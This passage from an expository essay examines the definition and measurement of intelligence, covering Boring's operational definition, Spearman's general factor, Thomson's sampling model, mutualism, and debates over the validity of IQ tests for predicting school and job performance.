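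This shows that one need not define intelligence before testing it. Circularity is normal at the start and may do no harm, but Akbay thinks intelligence testers are still caught in it. He calls their history "degenerate bootstrapping", in which researchers kept adjusting definitions, tests and theories to fit one another without much help from outside. In Akbay's view, school marks are a poor substitute for melting silver because school exams resemble intelligence tests. Even brain scans don't automatically help, because researchers often judge a brain measure by how well it correlates with IQ. Akbay also sees stagnation in the content of the most popular tests, which has barely changed in a century.

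Akbay's argument is convincing where testers have checked tests against other tests. It is less convincing as a description of the whole field, because psychologists have long compared scores with performance at work, and whether a mechanic can repair an engine doesn't depend on any test. Such comparisons are part of the study of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the attribute its makers claim. Intelligence tests also provide less information than thermometers. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* distinguishes thermometers from the earlier thermoscopes, which showed only that one thing was hotter than another. An intelligence test is still closer to a thermoscope, because an IQ is a rank within a norm group.

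The complaint therefore still holds against the definition, which doesn't explain the choice of tests, but it isn't a good reason to give up testing.

### One intelligence per test

Bridgman held that different operations define different concepts. If he was right, the Stanford-Binet defines one intelligence, the WAIS-5 another and Raven's Progressive Matrices a third. In practice, psychologists often treat IQs from different tests as interchangeable, although the scores can differ.

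Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.8, which is high, and that a woman scores 130 on the first. She is 30 points above average. Her expected score on the second test is closer to the average, because the correlation isn't perfect:

expected score = 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 124

People who score 130 on the first test won't all get 124 on the second. Their scores will spread around it with a standard deviation of

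15 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 9

To reach 130 again, she has to beat her expected score by 6 points, or two thirds of a standard deviation. On a normal curve, the chance is about one in four. If a school programme for gifted pupils required an IQ of 130, about three quarters of the children who barely reached it on the first test would miss it on the second.

Some of this is noise. People have good and bad days, and even the WAIS-IV and WAIS-5 correlate at only 0.92. By the same calculation, someone with 130 on one edition has about a one in three chance of reaching 130 on the other. A follower of Boring can allow for noise by defining the capacity as a person's average score over many sittings. But noise doesn't account for the whole gap. If both tests in the example have a reliability of 0.92, their correlation without noise can be estimated as 0.8 divided by 0.92, or 0.87. The square of 0.87 is about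 0.76, so the two capacities would share only about three quarters of their variation.

Under Boring's definition, the woman has one intelligence of 130 and another of around 124, and neither score is wrong. Most people would say that at least one of the scores misstates her intelligence.

L. J. Russell pointed out an absurd consequence of this in 1928, a year after Bridgman's book came out. If every procedure has its own concept, it means nothing when a ruler and triangulation give the same length. The agreement is no more significant than a thermometer in a person's mouth and a ruler across the chest both reading 37. Strictly, two rulers would define two concepts, and so would one ruler used by two people. The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that science would end up with endless concepts of length and temperature, when its aim was to describe the world with as few concepts as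 possible.

Tests that correlate at 0.8 don't agree within experimental error, so they don't meet Bridgman's condition for treating different methods as measures of the same concept. The 1945 symposium didn't solve the problem either. Boring answered that two operations can define the same concept only if somebody has established that they are equivalent, and Bridgman thought it was never safe to assume that they are.

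One could accept the consequence and always name the test, as in "WISC-V intelligence". This is consistent, but then nobody may assume that a finding about one test holds for another, and the word "intelligence" adds nothing. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014) defends a version of this option, in which an IQ is an index like the Dow Jones average and a different choice of subtests makes a different index. The alternative is to move to a common factor, as Boring himself did, which restores a single concept but abandons the definition.

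Of the logical objections to the definition, this is the most damaging, because Boring wrote as though "the tests" all tested one thing.

### Back to the ordinary word

A stipulated meaning is harmless if people stick to it. In physics, a porter who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it, and nobody takes this to mean that the porter is lazy. Boring wanted people to use "intelligence" with the same care. He wrote that no harm need result if we remember that measurable intelligence is simply what the tests test.

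Boring didn't always keep to his own definition. His paragraph about young children begins with "the intelligence which the tests test", but by the time he calls intelligence predetermined at five, he has dropped that qualification. A parent who read only that conclusion would have thought it was about the child's mind, and would have found it more alarming than the news that children tend to keep their rank on the Stanford-Binet.

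Other people's slips had worse consequences. Before the tests, Akbay writes, a person counted as feeble-minded if they couldn't function in society. Terman thought this standard depended too much on time and place, and in 1916 he replaced it with a score, so that an adult with a mental age of 11, or an IQ of about 68, counted as feeble-minded. The new meaning was much more precise, but the word still implied that a person couldn't manage in life, and institutions still confined people classed as feeble-minded.

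In 1974 the philosophers Ned Block and Gerald Dworkin complained that psychometricians, the psychologists who specialise in mental measurement, wanted to "have their cake and eat it too". Akbay takes this to mean that testers used Boring's narrow definition but interpreted the scores as measurements of something real in the mind. The narrow definition is easy to defend because it commits testers to so little, but people care about the results because they understand "intelligence" in its ordinary sense.

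Boring objected to a definition by his student B. F. Skinner on grounds he could also have raised against calling a test score "intelligence". In 1930 Skinner, later a well-known behaviourist, proposed to define a reflex as an observed correlation between a stimulus and a response. According to Verhaegh, Boring wrote back asking "What is the use?" and said that Skinner had given the word a "very broad, strange, almost bizarre meaning" when terms for such correlations already existed.

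This complaint is about how people use the definition, not about its logic. A careful writer can avoid the slide by replacing "intelligence" with "score on the WAIS-5" throughout and checking that the argument still works. But the record of Boring, who warned his readers about the problem in his opening paragraphs, suggests that care isn't a reliable safeguard.

### "A very general mental capability"

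Most researchers who use the tests would say that none of this applies to them, because they don't accept Boring's definition. According to *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, the first thing psychology students learn about the definition is that it is "just silly". The best-known statement of what test researchers believe instead comes from Linda Gottfredson of the University of Delaware. In the autumn of 1994, newspapers were full of arguments about *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray on IQ and American society. Gottfredson thought many of its critics were misinforming the public about intelligence research, so she drafted 25 conclusions she considered mainstream. The *Wall Street Journal* printed them that December with the signatures of 52 professors.

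In *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, Gottfredson describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. She says it is more than "test-taking smarts" and that intelligence tests measure it well. Although the tests differ in content, she writes, "they all measure the same intelligence".

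The signatures are weaker evidence of a consensus than they look. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers, who had about a week to reply and no chance to revise the text. Of the 100 who answered in time, 48 declined to sign. Only seven of these said the statement didn't represent the mainstream. Eleven didn't know whether it did, and 30 had other reasons, such as the wording or the likely effect on their funding. Four people disputed the concept of general intelligence. Many experts supported the statement, but Gottfredson chose whom to ask, and she warns against drawing conclusions about the people who declined.

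Her description avoids most of the trouble with Boring's definition. "The tests measure intelligence" is no longer true by definition, because a test could fail to measure a general capability for reasoning and learning. When two tests give the woman with 130 different scores, at least one score can be wrong. Testers also have a reason to prefer matrix puzzles to spelling bees, though the description is too vague to settle hard cases. It includes learning from experience, but none of the ten primary subtests of the WISC-V requires a child to learn something over several days and then use it.

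Gottfredson still includes a version of Boring's position. Her ninth point, on the connection between IQ and success in school, work and other parts of life, ends with the sentence "Whatever IQ tests measure, it is of great practical and social importance." Someone who doubted her entire definition could accept this sentence, because it is about scores and what they predict. It doesn't support her claim that all the tests measure the same intelligence. Researchers base that claim mainly on the positive correlations between the tests.

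## Do correlated scores show that there is one real ability behind them?

Researchers agree that scores on different tests are correlated. The single weighted total that captures the most variation in a battery of tests usually accounts for 40 to 60% of the differences in scores, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a paper on general factors in AI models. Researchers disagree about what causes the correlations. A single ability that feeds into every test would make scores rise together, but so would several arrangements with no general ability, and some of these produce exactly the same numbers.

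### Spearman's one factor

In the one-factor model, a person's z-score on a test has two parts:

z = λg + √(1 − λ²) s

Here g is the person's general ability, λ is the test's loading, and s is an ability that only this test needs. If the specific abilities are unrelated, any two tests have only g in common. This is why multiplying the loadings of each pair of tests gave the correlations in the invented table, where the loadings were 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for matrices and 0.6 for digit span.

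Three correlations can't put this model to much of a test, but a fourth task can break it. Add a symbol-copying task with a loading of 0.5, which should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with matrices and 0.30 with digit span. Then split the four tests into two pairs, in each of the three possible ways, and multiply the correlations of the pairs:

- vocabulary–matrices × digit span–copying = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
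- vocabulary–digit span × matrices–copying = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- vocabulary–copying × matrices–digit span = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products match because each contains all four loadings once. For most sets of four tests, the products would differ if something other than a single factor connected the tests, so comparing them seems to be a real test of the theory.

In 1904 Spearman looked for a rougher version of the same pattern. For 22 boys at a preparatory school, he collected class rankings, rankings in music, and measures of how well they could tell musical tones apart.

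| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | 0.83 | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |

If a single factor explains the correlations, the ratio between any two columns of the correlation table should be the same in every row. Dividing the classics column by the English column gives 1.24 for French, 1.09 for maths, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. These ratios are impressively regular, since with 22 boys chance alone could easily shift a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 by 0.15.

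Spearman's boldest claim came from the 24 oldest children at a village school. He tested how finely they could distinguish tones, shades and weights, and had three people rank them by intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. The sensory and intellectual rankings correlated only 0.38 on average. But the measures were rough, and errors of measurement lower correlations. To correct for this, Spearman used the average correlation among the intelligence rankings, 0.55, and among the senses, 0.25:

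0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25) ≈ 1.02

(He printed 1.01, presumably from unrounded figures.) A true correlation can't exceed 1. A second method gave 1.04 when he pooled all three rankings of each kind and 0.96 when he pooled them two at a time. He therefore settled on 1.00 and concluded that what the senses have in common is the same as what the intelligences have in common.

The data can't support that much precision. If the senses had correlated 0.35 with one another instead of 0.25, a difference that chance could easily produce in a sample of 24 children, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87. Spearman checked his formula by having a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated 0.52, and the formula corrected this to 1.00, as it should have. So the formula works when two sets of rough measurements measure the same thing, but he didn't try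 it on scores with many overlapping causes.

Spearman knew that such causes were possible. He wrote that two men's wealth will rise and fall together if they own the same stock, whereas the weather was supposed to follow sunspots through "a more complicated interaction of forces". He called the distinction between these two kinds of link "superficial", and his main law allows for one common function "or group of Functions". The later dispute is mostly about this distinction.

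### Thurstone's seven abilities

In 1921 L. L. Thurstone doubted that anyone had measured intelligence as such. In 1938 he analysed 56 tests without positing a general factor and found seven "primary mental abilities": verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, space, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

In factor analysis, the correlations limit how many factors a researcher needs, but the researcher can rotate those factors without fitting the correlations any worse, just as a street map stays accurate whichever way one turns it. Spearman's followers chose a first factor that ran through all the tests. Thurstone rotated the factors until each test loaded highly on as few of them as possible, which made each factor easy to name. Both descriptions can reproduce the same table of correlations.

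Thurstone's seven abilities seemed separate in his first studies, but his subjects were mostly university students. Correlations shrink in a group that has already been through a selection, because its members differ less. (Spearman had used this argument in 1904 to explain away some very low correlations from Columbia University.) Among schoolchildren the seven abilities correlated with one another, so researchers could extract a general factor from them. Modern test makers mostly accept this compromise between separate abilities and a general factor, and the three-layer Cattell-Horn-Carroll model developed from it. But a general factor extracted this way is still a summary of correlations, and its cause is no easier to identify.

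### Thomson's dice

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, showed that a table of correlations could pass Spearman's test without a general factor behind it. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he simulated a class of 36 boys taking ten tests. He and his students threw 145 dice for each boy, and the boy's score on a test was the sum of the dice assigned to it. Of the 145, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 dice each counted towards two to five tests, so none counted towards all ten.

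Thomson then applied Spearman's criterion, which should be about 1 if there is a general factor. It was 1.04, and a stricter version gave 1.01. He calculated that even with a thousand boys, nobody could have distinguished his table from one with a real general factor.

Spearman objected that the overlaps were prearranged, and they were. In later versions Thomson left them to chance. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small independent elements, which he called bonds, and that each person has some good ones and some bad ones, with no tendency for the good ones to go together. A vocabulary test draws on 640 of them at random, matrices on 490 and digit span on 360. Vocabulary and matrices can then expect to share 1,000 × 0.64 × 0.49, or about 314 elements. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of the product of the numbers they use:

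r = 314 / √(640 × 490) = 314 / 560 = 0.56

More generally, two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the elements have an expected correlation of

r = √(p₁ × p₂)

That gives √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 for vocabulary and digit span, and √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 for matrices and digit span. All three correlations are the same as in Spearman's model. A fourth test that uses 25% of the elements would also pass the check on pairs. So when a psychologist reports that vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g, the test may depend heavily on one general ability, or it may use 64% of a very large number of unrelated elements.

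In 1916, Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is "a fiction". He thought the mathematics left its existence an open question.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, sides with Spearman and denies that the random version is a rival theory. Tredoux argues that because any bond can contribute to any test, each bond is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson has only replaced one g with "a gaggle of little gs". Tredoux also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would select the right share of bonds for a task, or what would stop them all from working on the same part of it.

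The second complaint is fair, because Thomson offered a statistical model without explaining the psychology behind it. The first is partly right, because someone whose elements are mostly good will tend to do well on everything, and one could call that person generally able. But two people with the same total may get it from entirely different elements. In Spearman's theory, they have the same amount of one thing, and it makes sense to look for that thing in the brain. If Thomson was right, there is no single thing to find, only the sum of many elements.

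### Abilities that help each other

Unlike those two theories, a third explanation considers how the mind develops in childhood. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that abilities begin unrelated and become correlated because each one helps the others to grow. For instance, a good short-term memory makes it easier to learn better strategies, and better strategies use memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, a term from ecology.

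Their analogy is a set of lakes. Suppose biologists measure water quality, fish and plants in many lakes, and find that lakes good in one respect tend to be good in the others. Factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality. Few biologists would look for the substance that causes it, because they know the parts of an ecosystem affect one another.

The model borrows an equation from population biology. Ability i has a level xᵢ, which changes over time at the rate

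dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. The first term is ordinary limited growth, which is quick at first and stops when the ability reaches its limit, Kᵢ. The constant aᵢ sets the speed. The second term is the help from other abilities, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability j gives to ability i.

With two abilities that support each other equally, growth stops when

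x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂ and x₂ = K₂ + Mx₁

Solving the pair gives

x₁ = (K₁ + MK₂) / (1 − M²) and x₂ = (K₂ + MK₁) / (1 − M²)

Each adult ability now depends on both limits. Suppose M is 0.3 and one person has a limit of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning. Both abilities end up at about 14.3. A second person, with a vocabulary limit of 12 and the same reasoning limit, reaches 16.5 in vocabulary and 14.9 in reasoning. The second person reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary.

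If the two limits are independent across people and vary equally, the correlation between the finished abilities is

r = 2M / (1 + M²)

At M = 0.3 this is 0.6 / 1.09, or about 0.55, which is almost the correlation between vocabulary and matrices in the table. Nothing in the model corresponds to g. (M has to stay below 1, or the abilities push each other up forever. The ecologist Robert May called this an "orgy of mutual benefaction".)

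Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities. The limits on these abilities were independent, but every pair of abilities supported each other weakly (M = 0.05). The abilities ended up correlating at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the results well. With correlations of that size, the best weighted total accounts for 53% of the variation, in the middle of the range for real tests. The researchers also simulated a g theory, in which the limits correlated at 0.5 and the abilities did not support each other, and got similar correlations. When they instead made the abilities support each other more strongly within four groups than between them, four group factors appeared with a general factor on top.

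The simulations show that mutualism could produce the correlations. They don't show that it does, because the values of M were chosen for the purpose, and nobody has a table of how much each real ability helps each of the others.

### Bottlenecks

In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which keeps Thomson's overlapping elements but describes them more specifically. According to the theory, a test item requires some processes specific to its material, such as rotating shapes or knowing words, and some executive processes, such as holding attention and keeping information in mind. Different tests require different executive processes, and no single process has to be involved in every test, but the executive processes overlap far more than the specific ones do.

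The processes also can't fully make up for one another. Suppose a person handles the visual side of a puzzle correctly 95% of the time but keeps track of the rules only 40% of the time. If both are necessary and they fail independently, the person solves 38% of such puzzles (0.95 × 0.40). Poor attention would also lower this person's score on word problems, so a weak executive process lowers scores on many tests.

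Unlike Thomson's unnamed elements, the theory explains why working memory and reasoning tests have high loadings on g. It also implies that correlations should be stronger among people with low scores, since they are the ones held back by the bottleneck. The evidence is mixed. Van der Maas and colleagues reviewed it ten years before the theory appeared and found that researchers had not consistently replicated the effect.

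### Cause or index?

These theories disagree about which way causes run between intelligence and test scores. In a reflective model, an unobserved attribute causes the scores, as a fever raises the readings of several thermometers. A different thermometer would still measure the same fever, and more thermometers would make the estimate more accurate. In a formative model, the total is an index that somebody builds from the scores. The cost of living, for example, is an index built from prices. It doesn't cause the price of bread, and leaving out rent produces a different index, not a less accurate reading of the old one.

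Spearman's g is reflective. Under mutualism the general factor is formative, because the abilities cause one another and the factor merely summarizes them. Kovacs and Conway also treat g as formative, though they regard the broad abilities beneath it as real causes of scores. Thomson held nearly the same position in 1950. Tredoux quotes him as writing that the dispute would disappear if factors were admitted to be only statistical coefficients, like "an index of the cost of living". Thomson dropped the passage from the next edition of his book.

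In 2014 Han van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Denny Borsboom used this distinction to defend Boring. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* argues that if mutualism is true, there is no hidden quantity for an IQ to measure. A factor analysis then produces just another weighted sum, and using such an elaborate method to get one is like "cutting butter with a razor". Since no set of weights is the correct one, the paper recommends choosing whichever index is most useful, usually the one that best predicts success at school or work. If people insist on calling the result a measurement of intelligence, then intelligence is whatever the tests measure.

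The article accepts that if owning books helps abilities grow, the number of books in a person's home might reasonably go into the index. This is odd, because most people would say that books can make a person more intelligent but are not part of the person's intelligence.

The argument shows that one can hold Boring's definition for a reason, and not only as a stopgap until a better theory arrives. But even if mutualism is true and there is no single g, it doesn't follow that intelligence is what the tests test. *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* compares intelligence to health, which has no gene of its own and no location in the body. Yet we don't define health as whatever a check-up measures. A check-up that ignored the kidneys would be a poor guide to health, and a doctor can say so without believing that health is a single hidden quantity. Similarly, someone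 who accepts mutualism can still object that a test leaves out an ability that matters.

### The case for a real g

In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether g depends on which test battery is used. They extracted a general factor from each of three separate batteries taken by the same adults. The factors correlated almost perfectly, at above 0.95 according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, which is good evidence against the idea that each battery measures a different intelligence. A person's IQ can still differ from test to test, because IQ scores include noise and test-specific abilities that the factors mostly leave out.

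The finding doesn't favour Spearman over his rivals, though, because all three theories predict a near-perfect correlation. In Thomson's random version, the correlation between any two tests is √(p₁ × p₂), whether or not they belong to the same battery. One factor therefore fits all the tests together, and the factors from two batteries should correlate at 1. Splitting the 16 abilities in the mutualism simulation into two sets of eight gives the same result.

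Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and the best-known modern defender of g, had better arguments against Thomson, and van der Maas and colleagues list three. First, if a high loading means that a test uses many elements, narrow and simple tests should have low loadings, but some have high ones. Second, tests that share more elements should correlate more. Yet scanning a display and scanning one's memory correlate highly although they seem unrelated, while repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly. Third, if most tasks draw on most elements, brain damage should impair every ability a little, but it sometimes removes one and spares the rest.

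These are serious problems for Thomson's theory but not for mutualism, because two abilities can depend on each other during childhood and work separately afterwards. A child may need quick perception to learn to reason, while an adult who loses quick perception after a stroke may still reason well. Van der Maas and colleagues make this reply, which is reasonable but also makes their theory harder to disprove.

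Jensen's genetic argument is harder to answer. Twin studies put the heritability of IQ, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, at 0.5 to 0.8. Jensen found that scores on tests with higher loadings on g also tended to be more heritable, with a correlation above 0.5 across tests. We would expect this pattern if g were a biological property and the tests reflected it to different degrees.

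Mutualism can explain part of this. In the two-ability model, a gene that changes only the limit on reasoning also affects vocabulary, because K₂ appears in the formula for x₁. So a general factor can be highly heritable even if no gene affects more than one limit, and a gene can be associated with many tests without being a gene for g. But van der Maas and colleagues found that they also had to add small correlations, between 0.01 and 0.09, among the genetic influences on different limits to reproduce Jensen's pattern. They admit that correlated limits go against the idea of the model, since they bring back a little of the common cause it was meant to avoid.

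Geneticists have found no single gene with a strong effect on IQ, and the 2014 defence of Boring predicts that a search for one will fail. The lack of such a gene is weak evidence against g, because height also depends on many genes with tiny effects and is still a single quantity.

The brain evidence is weaker than the genetic evidence. Tredoux gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence in adults, so brain size is associated with only about a sixth of the variation in intelligence. Researchers have also found correlations with reaction time, the speed of nerve signals and the brain's use of glucose, but none of these comes close to being g.

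g may be real without being a single process. Jensen called it a "distillate" of performance on many tasks, and van der Maas and colleagues note that he sometimes accepted that it might not correspond to any one process. General brain health, for example, could be a real common cause of test scores and still be made up of many things. This version of g is more plausible than Spearman's "one great common Intellective Function", but harder to distinguish from Thomson's large collection of small elements.

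### What could tell the theories apart?

More correlations from a single round of testing won't settle whether one real ability lies behind the scores. In *Measuring mental capacity*, Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013) fitted a modern version of Thomson's model to test scores. They describe it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, although the two imply "radically different interpretations of how the brain works". Some forms of mutualism are also equivalent to a factor model. Other forms are not, such as a ring of abilities in which each helps only its neighbour, but real tests don't show the correlations that a ring would produce.

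Van der Maas and colleagues think the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. A measurable property of the brain that did so would largely settle the question, but a correlation of 0.4 is far from perfect.

They also say that a strong general factor in infants would count against mutualism, since abilities that have barely begun to grow have had no time to help one another. Correlations between tasks are much lower among babies of 7 and 12 months than among older children. This fits mutualism, but babies are difficult to test, and noisy measurements would lower the correlations under any theory. Scores from the first three years also barely predict scores at 18, while scores from late childhood predict them fairly well. Mutualism and the simulated g theory both reproduce this rise in correlation, because it comes from the growth equation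 they share.

Testing the same people repeatedly is more promising. Under mutualism, if two children reason equally well, the one with the larger vocabulary should gain more in reasoning over the next few years, and a child with better reasoning should gain more words. If g alone drives growth, neither ability should add to the other's growth. Psychologists who tested teenagers and young adults twice, about a year and a half apart, found that those with better vocabulary gained more in matrix reasoning, and vice versa. This favors mutualism over the simplest g theory but doesn't prove it, because a good school or a bookish family might improve vocabulary first and reasoning later without either ability helping the other.

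An experiment could rule that out by raising one ability and measuring the others. If teaching words to a randomly chosen group of children later improved their reasoning, the result would be hard to explain with Spearman's model. If their reasoning didn't improve, the result would be less informative. In the mutualism equation, the final level of an ability depends on the limits and not on where it started, so the gains from a course that gives children a head start without raising any limit should fade. Van der Maas and colleagues expect that training working memory may do little for general intelligence, and a believer in g would expect the same.

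## What would show that a test measures more than skill at the test?

Lippmann wanted proof that people who did well on intelligence tests also did well outside them. Testers can check this by comparing scores with results at school and work, without first deciding whether Spearman or Thomson was right. A century of such checks has connected the scores to many outcomes outside the tests, though it is harder to say what the connection is.

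### Marks and job ratings

School results give the highest correlations. In 2015 Bettina Roth and colleagues combined 240 samples, with more than 100,000 pupils, and estimated that intelligence test scores and school grades correlate at 0.54. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues reported on about 70,000 English children who took ability tests at 11 and national exams at 16. A general factor from the tests correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from the exams. This figure is much higher partly because factors leave out much of the noise in single scores. The correlation is still impressive for tests and exams taken five years apart, even allowing for Akbay's point that exams resemble intelligence tests.

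Job performance is a better check, because most jobs don't look much like a vocabulary test. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability correlates 0.51 with job performance, usually as rated by supervisors, and this was the standard figure for two decades. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, concluded that researchers had overestimated how well many hiring methods predict performance, typically by 0.10 to 0.20. Their estimate for mental ability is 0.31. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, now have the highest estimate, at 0.42.

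With a correlation of 0.51, about 67% of people in the top half on the test would also be in the top half at work. With a correlation of 0.31, about 60% would be, and with no correlation, 50% would be.

Most of the drop comes from changing one correction. Employers can rate only the people they hire, and if they hire by test score, this selection shrinks the correlation, as it did among Thurstone's university students. Researchers undo the shrinkage with

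corrected r = Ur / √(1 + (U² − 1)r²)

where U is the spread of scores among applicants divided by the spread among employees. Suppose the correlation among employees is 0.31. If the employer took the top half of applicants by test score, the spread among employees is only 0.60 of what it was among applicants. U is then 1.67, and the correlation rises to 0.48.

In many studies, however, researchers tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen by other means, such as interviews. Sackett and colleagues found no other common hiring method that correlates much above 0.50 with ability tests. At a correlation of 0.50, the spread of employees' test scores is at least 0.90 of the applicants' spread, unless the firm hired a tenth of applicants or fewer, and the correction raises 0.31 only to about 0.34. Earlier analysts often calculated U from the few studies that recorded applicants' scores,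 then applied it to all the others. Sackett and colleagues admit that they had used this approach and taught it to their students.

The revision started an argument. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, argued against leaving studies of existing employees uncorrected. Critics also pointed out that firms often combine several hiring methods, and that the combination could correlate with ability well above 0.50. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argued that cognitive tests show similar raw correlations whether researchers test applicants or employees, so the range of scores has probably narrowed to a similar degree in both groups. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour a correction whenever the necessary information exists. They maintained in *A reply to commentaries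 on revisiting the design of selection systems* that the narrowing among existing employees is often negligible. Many of the original studies don't record how the firm chose its staff, so nobody can look up how much the range narrowed. The true correlation between test scores and job performance may well be above 0.31, but applying one correction to every study is hard to defend.

The correlation with job performance also depends on how performance is measured. In Project A, a large study of American soldiers, general mental ability correlated 0.47 with general soldiering proficiency before any correction, but only 0.15, even after correction, with a factor drawn from supervisors' and fellow soldiers' ratings. The proficiency measure included practical tasks, which counts in favour of intelligence tests, but it also included written tests of job knowledge.

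### Prediction is not measurement

These correlations make it hard to believe that the tests measure only skill at taking tests, but they don't show what else the tests measure. A family's income also predicts a child's marks, though it isn't a measure of the child's intelligence. Schools' use of the tests could also cause part of the correlation, since a child placed in a fast class because of a high score will probably learn more there.

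*Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) argues that a test can correlate with something without measuring it. Nobody designs an IQ test to measure college grades, which anyone can look up. If correlation were enough, every test would measure an indefinite number of things, and nearly everything would measure nearly everything else to some extent.

They also show why it doesn't help to define intelligence, in Boring's way, as a person's average score over endless sittings of a test. Every test, even a badly written football quiz, measures its own average perfectly.

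To claim more than this, a tester needs an account of construct validity, and psychologists have developed three main ones.

### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote for testers who have no outside result good enough to serve as the standard. Their main example is a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. Testers can use the score to predict sweating without interpreting it, but saying that the test measures proneness to anxiety is an interpretation, and the test might measure academic ambition instead.

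The researcher therefore works out what else should be true under each interpretation. If the test measures anxiety, it should correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and patients with anxiety disorders should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, it should correlate with career plans. Cronbach and Meehl call these connections a "nomological network", a system of laws that link an attribute to other attributes and to things people can observe. On their account, saying what anxiety or intelligence is means describing its place in the network.

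They show how this might work with an imaginary intelligence test. Its vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities tasks correlate, while reaction time and judging the middle of a line do not and are dropped. The researcher decides that intelligence is skill with words, which fits the finding that low scorers misread complicated directions and fall for bad arguments. Then a block puzzle with mimed instructions loads highly on the same factor, and the researcher has to think again. Boring's definition would give no reason to reconsider, because it includes no claim about what the first tests had in common.

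IQ scores fit into a fairly good network of other findings. They rise through childhood, stay reasonably stable afterwards and correlate with school marks, job performance and, modestly, brain size. This is much more than one would expect if the tests measured only a knack for taking them. But the theories of Spearman, Thomson and the mutualists are all compatible with these findings, so the findings suggest that the tests measure something broad without showing what it is.

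A network can also protect a test from evidence that should count against it. Psychologists first valued Binet's scale because it agreed with teachers. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if a child now has an IQ of 135 and three teachers complain about how stupid the child is, we trust the test and ask what misled the teachers. They compare this to the way the thermometer replaced the human sense of heat, though thermometers had far better independent support. If we always side with the test, nothing a teacher notices can count against it. Cronbach and Meehl say that a tester must give up a claim after repeated negative results, and they admit that psychology's laws were so vague that the attributes they defined were vague too. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have carried out Cronbach and Meehl's programme, although nearly everybody uses the term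 "construct validity".

### A case for each use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and the actions people base on it, rather than to the test itself, and that it includes the social consequences of those actions. He explicitly rejected the idea that a score defines the attribute. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, turned a similar idea into a procedure in which the tester states an interpretation of the scores and then collects the kinds of evidence that interpretation requires.

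Whether the evidence for an IQ is good enough therefore depends on how the IQ is used. A school that wants to know which pupils will probably struggle next year mostly needs the correlation between IQ and marks, along with evidence that the extra help it offers does some good. Calling the same number a measure of general reasoning also requires ruling out other explanations. Nobody has the evidence needed to call it a measure of inborn worth, as Lippmann feared people would.

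Messick describes two ways in which a score can mislead. A test can leave out part of what it is meant to measure, as the WISC-V does if intelligence includes learning over several days. Or its scores can depend on something irrelevant. His example is a test of subject knowledge with needlessly difficult wording, which gives poor readers lower marks than they deserve. He admits that people often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. An employer whose workers have to read manuals may want the test to depend on reading.

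This is the most useful account for a school or a court, but most people are asking what IQ scores measure, and one can justify many uses of the scores without knowing that. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that the account leaves the attribute itself largely unexplained, and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network for judging tests of AI models.

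### An attribute that causes the scores

The third account, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. It would still be valid even if temperature predicted nothing that anyone cared about.

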